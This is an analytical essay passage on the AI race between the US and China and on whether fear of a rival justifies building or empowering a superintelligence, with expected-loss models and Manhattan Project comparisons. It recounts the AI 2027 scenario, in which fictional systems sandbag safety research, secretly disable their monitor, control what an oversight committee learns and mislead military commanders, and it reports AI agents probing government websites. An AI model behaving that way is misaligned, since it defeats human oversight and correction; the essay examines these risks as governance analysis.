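Belfield thinks that scientists can gain real influence over a project by leaving it or threatening to leave. In his judgement, AI researchers' opposition to lethal autonomous weapons has already slowed American work on them. The threat is strongest while the project depends on the scientists who might leave, and by July 1945 the Manhattan Project no longer depended on those in Chicago. Researchers at AI companies may lose their power in a similar way if Aschenbrenner is right that AI systems will take over much of the work of improving AI, since the companies would then need them less.

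## Is a rival racing to superintelligence now, and how could anyone tell?

China's government wants the country to be a world leader in AI, but the public evidence does not show a crash programme to build superintelligence before the United States. Chinese companies trail the best American ones, and most of them let anyone download their models. The fiercest race is among American companies. Outsiders know far more about Chinese AI than Vannevar Bush knew about German uranium in 1942, though they cannot rule out a secret project.

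A government can spend heavily on AI without racing to superintelligence. Here, a sprint means a state-led effort to build superintelligence first by concentrating money, chips and the best researchers on it. Germany had a uranium programme but never made that kind of effort to build a bomb.

### What China plans and spends

In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues judged that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They do not see the level of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they say China is not obviously talking or acting like a country trying to get there first, "at any rate in public". That qualification matters because the United States did not talk publicly about an atomic bomb in 1943 either.

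The Chinese government's published plans are mostly about using AI. A 2017 national plan aimed to make China a leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued AI Plus, a programme to spread AI through industry, science and public services, with targets for how widely people use it. Neither plan sets out a project to build superintelligence.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who has studied the rhetoric of the AI race, goes further than Rendall and colleagues, who quote him. He concludes that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar argument: a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and hardly anyone outside the West promotes the stronger versions of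 the story. But this is evidence about who tells the story, which could still be true even if the people telling it have an interest in doing so.

The best evidence that China is racing to superintelligence comes from Chinese companies and state bodies. Eddie Wu, the head of the technology company Alibaba, said in September 2025 that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. *The three main doctrines* also cites a Bank of China announcement of 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, in AI investment, and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the Chinese army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries.

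None of this shows that China is rushing to build superintelligence. Wu was speaking for a company, and American executives say much the same. An army can use AI to make faster decisions without trying to build superintelligence. The travel advice would make sense if China feared spying or arrests, whatever its researchers were working on. The Bank of China spread its trillion yuan over five years and the whole AI industry. That is 200 billion yuan a year, or about 0.14 per cent of China's national income, roughly a third of the share of American national income that the Manhattan Project took in its peak year. Other lenders and local governments also fund AI, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale.

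Chips are a better test, because a country in a hurry needs computing power now. The most advanced chip that American companies may sell to China under licence is Nvidia's H200. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on 20 November 2026 that there had been few Chinese orders for it, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He explained that China was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind". A government that expected the race to end in two or three years would probably buy every H200 it could get. China seems to care more about independence from American suppliers, which fits a long rivalry better than a sprint. But Chinese companies can rent better chips in other countries, so few orders do not prove that they lack computing power.

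The United States is not behaving like a country in a race for survival either. Rendall and colleagues note that it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, for instance by allowing H200 exports to China. On 20 November President Trump said he wanted China to get only "older chips", and that if America did not sell chips, the Chinese would make their own, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

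Official language adds to the confusion. Trump now calls AI in general "super intelligence", or SI, and so do his officials. When he said in November that the United States was "proud to be the world leader in superintelligence", he was not claiming that the country had built a system far more capable than people. A Chinese analyst who took the words literally could conclude that the United States was racing to build such a system.

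### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, so the estimate also roughly measures how far open models trail closed American ones.

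Later test scores also show an American lead. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis, which combines several tests into one index, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58. The same month, the Chinese company Xiaomi said its newest open-weight model scored 46.3 on the index, ahead of two other Chinese models at 45 and 44, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). These scores can't be converted precisely into a lead in months, and companies can tune their models to do well on tests.

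Even a small gap would not prove that China is racing, because following costs less than leading. The leader shows what is possible, as Hiroshima did for Stalin, and followers can read published research or train their models on the leader's outputs. A company that only wanted to sell a good product at a low price would also try to stay a few months behind the frontier. If a seven-month gap is as likely under ordinary business competition as in a race, finding one should not change the estimated chance that China is racing.

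A rival whose models test far behind the leader's could still be racing. The Soviet Union was years behind the United States in 1946 and was racing to build an atomic bomb. Tests also cover only the models that outsiders can use, so they would miss a secret project that released nothing.

Observers have already read too much into one Chinese success. In January 2025 the company DeepSeek released a model that people called a "Sputnik moment", and American technology shares fell sharply. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* reports later analysis suggesting that the model's performance was predictable from existing trends, and notes doubts about its advertised training cost. It adds that Western observers have tended to overestimate Chinese progress. Next time they may underestimate a rival, as happened with the Soviet bomb.

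### The race between companies

The passage that *The three main doctrines* quotes ends with the claim that the actual race to AGI is mostly between companies based in the United States. Spending supports this. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, much of it in data centres, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). That is about 26 times the yearly average of the Bank of China's programme. These companies sell competing products and say openly that they want to stay ahead, so outsiders can tell they are racing without espionage.

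The race has already weakened one promise. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge, and under its new policy it would not pause without a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). One argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may only give the lead to a careless one. But at most one company can have a significant lead, so if every company adopted this condition, all but one could continue at any time, and in a close race none would have to stop.

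Seven months later, in his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) describes the three steps he proposed: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed itself only to the first, which a company can take without waiting for its rivals.

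The rivals were divided along similar lines. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

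Trump rejected the idea, saying the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Rendall and colleagues quote his slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which has no legal force.

OpenAI did stop some of its work that month, for its own reasons. In *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026), the Associated Press reported that the company paused after disclosing that its AI agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had better safeguards. A company can therefore halt work while its competitors carry on, at least for a while and when its own systems have alarmed it. Stopping because of a danger that has not yet appeared is harder.

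On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that superintelligence was arriving. He had co-written *Superintelligence Strategy*, the 2025 proposal for deterrence by mutual sabotage. According to VOA, he now found it "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a system a thousand times smarter than they are, and he urged AI researchers to leave their "default path". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

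### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments began to talk while their companies competed. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of AI safety talks. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes the Commerce Ministry as saying that the first session took place in September, during trade negotiations. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) noted that Trump was publicly rejecting such guardrails at the time.

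When Xi visited Washington that month, the governments made the talks official. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, another exchange by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) also prints the Chinese version, which is nearly identical but calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The dialogue is about AI in general, though the American name makes it sound like an effort to control superintelligence.

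On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The United States has shared safety methods with an opponent before. Rendall and colleagues recall that it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authority. A Soviet nuclear accident would have endangered both countries, and neither the United States nor China would gain if the other lost control of a superintelligence.

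A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that there was still no public statement of who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in overseas data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil and exempts companies headquartered in the United States. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.

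Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The next day Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that neither side would launch a major military operation without a human involved, and Trump said they would set up "joint guardrails" because AI "may be too super".

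These statements are a real change from September, when Trump was reluctant to add guardrails, but they commit neither country to much. VOA notes that the military agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks. Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would check it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The agreement restricts how the two countries use AI in war but doesn't limit how fast they develop it. Bessent said it had nothing to do with competition, and that American companies had to keep their lead to defend against dangerous Chinese models. At the same summit, Trump said he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI.

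The talks may be more useful for what each side learns. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, July 2026) reports that former officials think the talks give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and weaknesses. The Allies had no comparable talks with Germany. Chinese officials will show only what suits them, but the questions they ask can be revealing, as Berlin's questions about neutron shielding were in 1945. Trump and Xi were next due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

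### Signs of a sprint

*Safety Features* recommends several ways to follow a rival's work, including tracking data centres' electricity use, measuring chip smuggling, and keeping lists of the most important organisations and researchers. These methods resemble Major Calvert's lists of physicists and power plants for the Alsos mission. The table adds other signs an analyst might look for.

| Sign | Why it might show a sprint | How it could mislead |
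|---|---|---|
| Very large computing sites | Training the most advanced models takes a great deal of power and many chips | Ordinary customers use the same kind of site, and a project could rent chips abroad or divide its work among smaller sites |
| Leading researchers stop publishing | A secret project would not want rivals to read its results | Companies keep methods secret to protect their profits, and a project could go on publishing minor work |
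| Large state budgets | A sprint would cost far more than normal research | Announcements mix loans, old money and unrelated industries, while a secret budget would not appear at all |
| A rush to buy or smuggle chips | Speed would matter more than price or independence | Companies also stockpile when they expect tighter export controls |
| The state merges companies or takes over their computers | Concentrated effort separates a sprint from ordinary industrial growth | A government may want political control of its companies for other reasons |

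A halt in publishing is the sign with the clearest precedent, since Flerov inferred the existence of the American bomb project in 1942 after American physicists went silent. By that test China does not look like a country in a sprint. Its companies still release models that anyone can download, and Roytburg describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. The large American companies look more suspicious because they keep their best models closed, but they have commercial reasons for doing so, and the test could easily produce a false alarm in Beijing.

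Openness could also be a trick, which is how the Americans explained away German papers on fission in 1943. But releasing a strong model helps a company's competitors, so a project that wanted a decisive advantage would more likely release weaker models and keep its best one secret. If the models that Chinese companies release fall further behind what their computers and researchers should be able to produce, that would be a sign that they are holding better ones back.

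Several signs together may also be weaker evidence than they seem. As an invented example, suppose an analyst starts with a 10 per cent chance that China is sprinting, then sees big state loans, limits on researchers' travel, and a drive to make chips at home. Suppose each sign is twice as likely if China is sprinting as if it isn't. If the three are independent, they multiply the odds by eight, from 1:9 to 8:9, and the probability rises to 47 per cent. But American export controls could have caused all three, since a country cut off from foreign chips has reason to fund its own industry and protect the people who run it. If the signs always arrive together, they count as one, so the odds only double and the probability rises to 18 per cent. An analyst should therefore ask whether one ordinary cause could explain all the signs.

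The most informative signs are those that ordinary competition would rarely produce. If several Chinese companies stopped releasing models at about the same time, and their leading researchers disappeared from public view while the state took control of their largest data centres, commercial motives would be a poor explanation. An analyst also needs to say in advance what evidence would lower the estimated likelihood that a rival is racing, or they may end up like Groves, whom hardly any evidence could reassure.

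### Who gains from saying that a race is on

American AI companies have already gained from the idea of a race with China. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, notes that OpenAI has opposed rules on the use of copyrighted material by saying they would hurt America in that race. Rendall and colleagues quote an essay in which Zuckerberg calls for measures that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". They say that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, and compare it to past cases in which groups with inside information and an interest in rearmament exaggerated foreign threats. They do not accuse everyone of bad faith, since some of these people probably believe what they say, as Compton probably did.

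Politicians can also use the race to argue against regulation. The Trump administration's 2025 AI plan has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls victory "imperative", which makes it easier to present any new rule as helping China.

Other people gain from denying that there is a race. A company that wants to sell chips to China benefits if Washington is not alarmed. Beijing has reason to present its work as peaceful and commercial while it objects to export controls. Researchers who want a moratorium have a stronger case if the rival is not racing. A speaker's interest is therefore a reason to look for independent evidence, whichever side the speaker takes.

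*Safety Features* proposes an AGI project with its own intelligence division, which would judge how far China had got. The division would know what to look for, but it would belong to an organisation whose budget depended on its findings. Groves was in the same position from 1943, when he ran both the bomb project and the search for a German one.

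## Does fear of a rival justify giving a superintelligence authority early?

Fear of a rival can be a good reason to build a superintelligence, but only if the builders will probably keep control of it. It is a much weaker reason to let the system make decisions by itself. Building a superintelligence, using it for one decisive act and giving it lasting authority are separate choices, and a country could make the first without either of the others.

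### Building, using and handing over

A decisive act is a single task, such as disabling every rival project, after which people take back control. Lasting authority means that the system's decisions on matters such as weapons, the economy or the design of the next system take effect without a person approving each one.

Building a superintelligence resembles building the bomb, with the important difference that a superintelligence, unlike a stored bomb, is already at work while still in the laboratory. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, a fictional American company called OpenBrain puts its best system, Agent-4, in charge of the company's cybersecurity because the system is very good at hacking and the company fears Chinese spies. Fear of a rival has given the system some authority, though nobody has formally decided to hand over power.

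A decisive act is more like the ultimatum Bertrand Russell wanted to give the Soviet Union than like Hiroshima. Russell wanted to use the American monopoly on the bomb to stop a rival from ever getting one, whereas Truman used the bomb on a country that had none. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* describes the years of that monopoly as a chance for the United States to become a singleton, a single power that nobody could challenge.

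The Manhattan Project is weakest as a precedent for giving a superintelligence lasting authority. The United States kept its bombs after 1945, but the president still decided whether to use them. Someone who gives a superintelligence authority gives up that kind of decision.

### What can be undone

| Step | The bomb | A superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Building it | Leaders could have stopped at any time before the Trinity test, though spies had already passed on some of the secrets | Developers can stop before a system becomes dangerous, if they can tell when that is |
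| Using it for a decisive act | Nobody could undo Hiroshima or make Stalin forget it | Rivals could replace ruined chips, but they would not forget who ruined them |
| Keeping it, or giving it authority | A president could dismantle the bombs, though not the knowledge of how to make them | People could take authority back only if the system let them and they could still manage without it |

Authority that is easy to withdraw on paper can be hard to withdraw in practice. By mid-2028 in the scenario, Agent-5, the successor to Agent-4, still needs permission for major decisions, but officials have come to depend on it and almost always accept its recommendations. Agent-5 has also secretly disabled the system meant to monitor it.

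People who favour racing can answer that waiting may be irreversible too, because a country that waits cannot undo that choice if a rival gains a permanent lead. This objection is fair, so choosing the option that seems easier to undo is not enough to settle the question.

But the lead has to be permanent, and the American atomic monopoly lasted only about four years. A superintelligence might give its owner a permanent lead, because the owner could use it to sabotage other projects or to improve the system faster than anyone could follow. The risk of a pause also depends on how long it is compared with the lead. A company can stop for one month and still lead if it is six months ahead, but not if it is only a week ahead.

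The best time to pause is not obvious either. Delay may help because researchers may learn more about safety from stronger systems, and what they learn from weak ones may stop being useful. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models both effects, in some cases assuming that half of what researchers know becomes useless each time capability rises by one unit. But delay also exposes people to the dangers of the stronger systems in the meantime. In one case, pausing when AI can take over the programming cuts the chance of catastrophe by 60 percentage points, to 15 per cent, and no later pause does better. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but they show that delaying a pause can be a mistake even if later research would be more productive.

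### The case for one decisive act

A power whose lead might not last could use it to stop anyone else from catching up. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom considers why a power with a decisive strategic advantage might hold back. It might doubt that it would succeed or be unwilling to accept the losses, and people plotting to seize power also have to fear that a smaller group among them will seize it first. As an example, he gives the United States after 1945. He thinks it could have established a singleton, a single decision-making authority at the top of the world order, but found the moral, political and human toll of a nuclear war too great.

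This probably exaggerates what the bomb could do, since the Harmon Report doubted that atomic attacks would defeat the Soviet Union. But Bostrom is right that scruples matter. A commenter on *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* points out that whether an advantage is decisive depends partly on its holder's values, which is a reason to fear a ruthless rival more than a scrupulous one with the same technology.

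Some people concerned with AI safety have proposed what they call a pivotal act, a single use of a safe AI system that prevents anyone from building an unsafe one. The usual example is to melt all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch sets out the reasoning:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its builders align it very carefully with human values.
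2. If the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one.
3. So the first group should use its AGI to destroy the hardware of the others.

Critch accepts the first two claims, except that he says the world, not the group, lets the other projects continue. He denies that the third follows, because the first group does not have to act alone. Before it has AGI, it will probably have other surprising systems, which it can show to influential outsiders who did not believe such things were possible. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation.

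Critch also thinks that planning a pivotal act does harm long before anyone carries it out. Staff who change jobs will spread word of the plan, and rival companies will fear an attack, hurry and take more risks. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, a follow-up post, adds that a chief executive would have reason to worry about employing people willing to break into other companies. And if an AGI carries out the attack, it might be deceiving the people who ordered it. Critch wants humanity to have ways to destroy the hardware of an AI that has escaped control, but he does not want AI companies to plan them.

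In the comments on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, a reader objected that Critch had never shown that getting all the major governments to act together would be easier than a pivotal act. Critch replied that the reader was judging the act without counting the effects of intending it. The failure of the Baruch Plan supports the reader's objection, because by 1946 everyone knew what an atomic bomb could do and the governments still could not agree on how to control it. But Critch's reply is a serious problem for anyone planning a pivotal act. The plan works only if they finish first with a system that obeys them, and frightened rivals make both less likely.

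A milder act would frighten people less. A commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* suggested using AGI to copy the brains of the best thinkers onto computers and run thousands of these copies at high speed. The copies could watch AI projects around the world and intervene only where necessary. But someone would still have to choose the thinkers, and rivals would still have to trust them.

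A lead in AI also does not by itself give a country a decisive advantage over others. Barnett and Scher list turning the lead into such an advantage as a separate task for an American national project, along with keeping the lead, avoiding war and keeping control of the system.

### When the rival is certainly racing

A pivotal act requires a system that does what its builders intend. Extending the model of the bomb decision shows how much depends on this. In that model, if a rival is certainly racing, staying out has an expected loss of 50. Racing has an expected loss of 20, plus 5 for the race itself, so racing is better, with a total loss of 25.

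Suppose one's own system has a 15 per cent chance of escaping control. Roussel and colleagues chose this figure partly because, in surveys of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on that scale. Suppose also that losing control counts as a loss of 200, four times as bad as facing the racing rival with nothing.

The expected loss from racing is now 25 + 0.15 × 200 = 55, while the loss from staying out is still 50, so staying out is better even though the rival is certainly racing. Racing would be worthwhile only if the chance of escape were below 12.5 per cent (25 / 200). Better intelligence about the rival cannot change this, since the model already assumes that the rival is racing.

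If the rival's system also has a 15 per cent chance of escaping, the expected loss from staying out is 50 + 30, or 80. If both sides build their systems and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.85², or about 28 per cent, and the expected loss from racing is 80.5. Staying out therefore removes less than half of the risk of an escape and reduces the expected loss by only 0.5. If both sides stopped, the expected loss would be zero.

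The result changes if the race ends once one side builds a superintelligence. The world then faces the same 15 per cent risk of escape whoever wins, so racing has a loss of 55 and staying out a loss of 80. This is the strongest case for racing in the model, but it fails if the race makes both sides too careless. If hurrying doubles the risk to 30 per cent, the loss from racing rises to 85. Racing is worthwhile only if the risk stays below 27.5 per cent.

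| What can go wrong if the rival is certainly racing | Loss from staying out | Loss from racing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system can escape | 50 | 25 | Race |
| Only one's own system can escape | 50 | 55 | Stay out |
| Either can escape, and both sides finish | 80 | 80.5 | Stay out, just |
| Either can escape, but only the winner finishes | 80 | 55 | Race |
| Only the winner finishes, and racing doubles the risk | 80 | 85 | Stay out |

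Adding the losses double-counts some of the harm, because a rival whose system has escaped has not won. Correcting for this does not change which choice is better in any row.

Even when racing is the better choice against a racing rival, it is a mistake if the rival stops. Racing alone has a loss of 5 + 30, or 35, compared with zero if neither side races. This is the trust dilemma, and *The Manhattan Trap* suggests that one state could resolve it by credibly promising to stop if the other does. Such a promise needs inspections to be believable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) admits that its proposal would give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and risk leaking secrets through inspections. It recommends the agreement anyway because it considers racing more dangerous.

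### A committee with a two-month lead

Agent-4 is a fictional example of a system that its owner, OpenBrain, has already built and must decide whether to trust. In the autumn of 2027, Agent-3, an older system that monitors Agent-4, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their work on some safety research, which suggests Agent-4 had been holding back. Probes of Agent-4's internal workings also show it thinking a lot about deception and AI takeover. The evidence is circumstantial, but it alarms some of OpenBrain's researchers, and a joint committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

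The worried researchers tell the committee that the whole project now depends on Agent-4 and that continuing to trust it risks an AI takeover. Others answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, the Chinese rival, is only two months behind. They think a slowdown would lose the lead unless the government bombed the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The chief executive proposes more safety training and closer monitoring, which would let work continue at almost full speed.

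The scenario has two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and in the other it votes 6–4 to slow down.

Under the same model, the committee should ask how likely it is that Agent-4 is working against its makers. Suppose that slowing down throws away the whole value of the lead, so that the loss rises from 20 to 50, and that continuing leads to a loss of control if Agent-4 is working against them. Then continuing is better only if the chance that it is doing so is below 15 per cent (30 divided by 200). If DeepCent would overtake and its system had a 15 per cent chance of escaping, slowing down would have a loss of 80 and the threshold would be 30 per cent. Even inconclusive evidence can put the chance well above 30 per cent.

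Groves would not believe that Germany had no bomb project until he had proof, and the officials in AI 2027 who vote to continue likewise want proof that Agent-4 is dangerous. Groves's demand was about the rival and theirs is about the project itself, but both leave the burden of proof on the people who want to stop.

In the ending where the committee continues, quick retraining removes the warning signs without fixing the problem. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests, and the company soon gives Agent-5 more autonomy so that it can win the race. By then China is three months behind and offers large concessions in return for a pause. The company's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" A month earlier, their reason for not stopping was that China was too close. The race ends with an AI system killing almost everyone.

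In the other ending, the committee first cuts Agent-4's copies off from their shared memory, and the company brings in dozens of outside researchers, who question the copies separately. The copies give contradictory accounts of their research, which is enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. Its first replacement makes AI research 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4, and DeepCent catches up. The United States regains the lead only because the president has merged the leading American projects, which gives OpenBrain half of the world's AI computing power.

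Kokotajlo and his colleagues decided in advance that Agent-4 was untrustworthy and that slowing down would expose it, so the endings are not evidence of how such a decision would turn out. They say the slowdown ending is not a recommendation. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from their group, the AI Futures Project, gives OpenBrain two American rivals only a month behind and questions whether it could shut Agent-4 down so easily.

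The group recommends the plan in *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, slowing down before any committee has to take such a vote. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the two countries agree on a ban that each can verify, and use the extra decade to work on alignment while keeping the process reversible. Thomas Larsen, a member of the group, told Axios in July 2026 that development should take "maybe a decade or so" rather than a single year.

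### Advice and authority

People could also ask a superintelligence for advice and keep the decisions for themselves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) discusses the related idea of leaving most hard problems until an aligned superintelligence can solve them. Waiting makes sense only if the system is aligned, and it does not help with decisions people must make before such a system exists. One of those decisions is whether to trust the system, and its own advice on that is of very little use.

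An AI that only gives advice can also gain authority. In the scenario, Agent-5 learns what evidence would make the committee stop and makes sure none appears. The committee still has the final say, but Agent-5 controls what the committee knows. One safeguard is to set limits on the system before anyone depends on it. *Safety Features* recommends that a project's board approve red lines on what AI systems may do in research, and that oversight increase as those systems speed up the work.

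### What would make the rival argument succeed

The argument for building first works only if all the conditions below hold. The table compares them with what people could reasonably believe about the German bomb in 1942 and at the end of 1944.

| Condition | 1942 | End of 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| The rival is likely enough to be racing | Yes, though it was not | No |
| It could finish first if one held back | Yes, as far as anyone knew | No |
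| Its victory would be terrible and hard to reverse | Terrible, though perhaps not permanent | The same, but no longer a real prospect |
| One's own weapon would stay under control | Yes, if the air would not ignite | Yes |
| Having it would protect against the rival's | Partly, if retaliation could deter Hitler | There was no German bomb to protect against |
| Nothing safer would work as well | Unclear, because few people had looked | No, because the Allied armies were already advancing on Germany |

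By these conditions, the case for the bomb was good in 1942 but no longer held by the end of 1944. For superintelligence, the most doubtful condition is that the builders would keep control, the condition the bomb met most easily.

To justify giving a system authority, it must also be true that people who make the decisions themselves, with the system only advising them, would lose to a rival who lets a system decide. That might be true in a war fought faster than people can think. The Manhattan Project didn't test this, because nobody gave the bomb authority to make decisions.

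*AI 2027* shows how leaders could wrongly conclude that this condition holds. In its 2028, American commanders drop their objections to taking people out of military decisions because they have heard that China is building terrifying new weapons with its AI. The warning comes from Agent-5, and the Chinese systems are making the same argument about America in Beijing. Leaders who would give an AI authority because of a rival need evidence about that rival from a source other than that AI.
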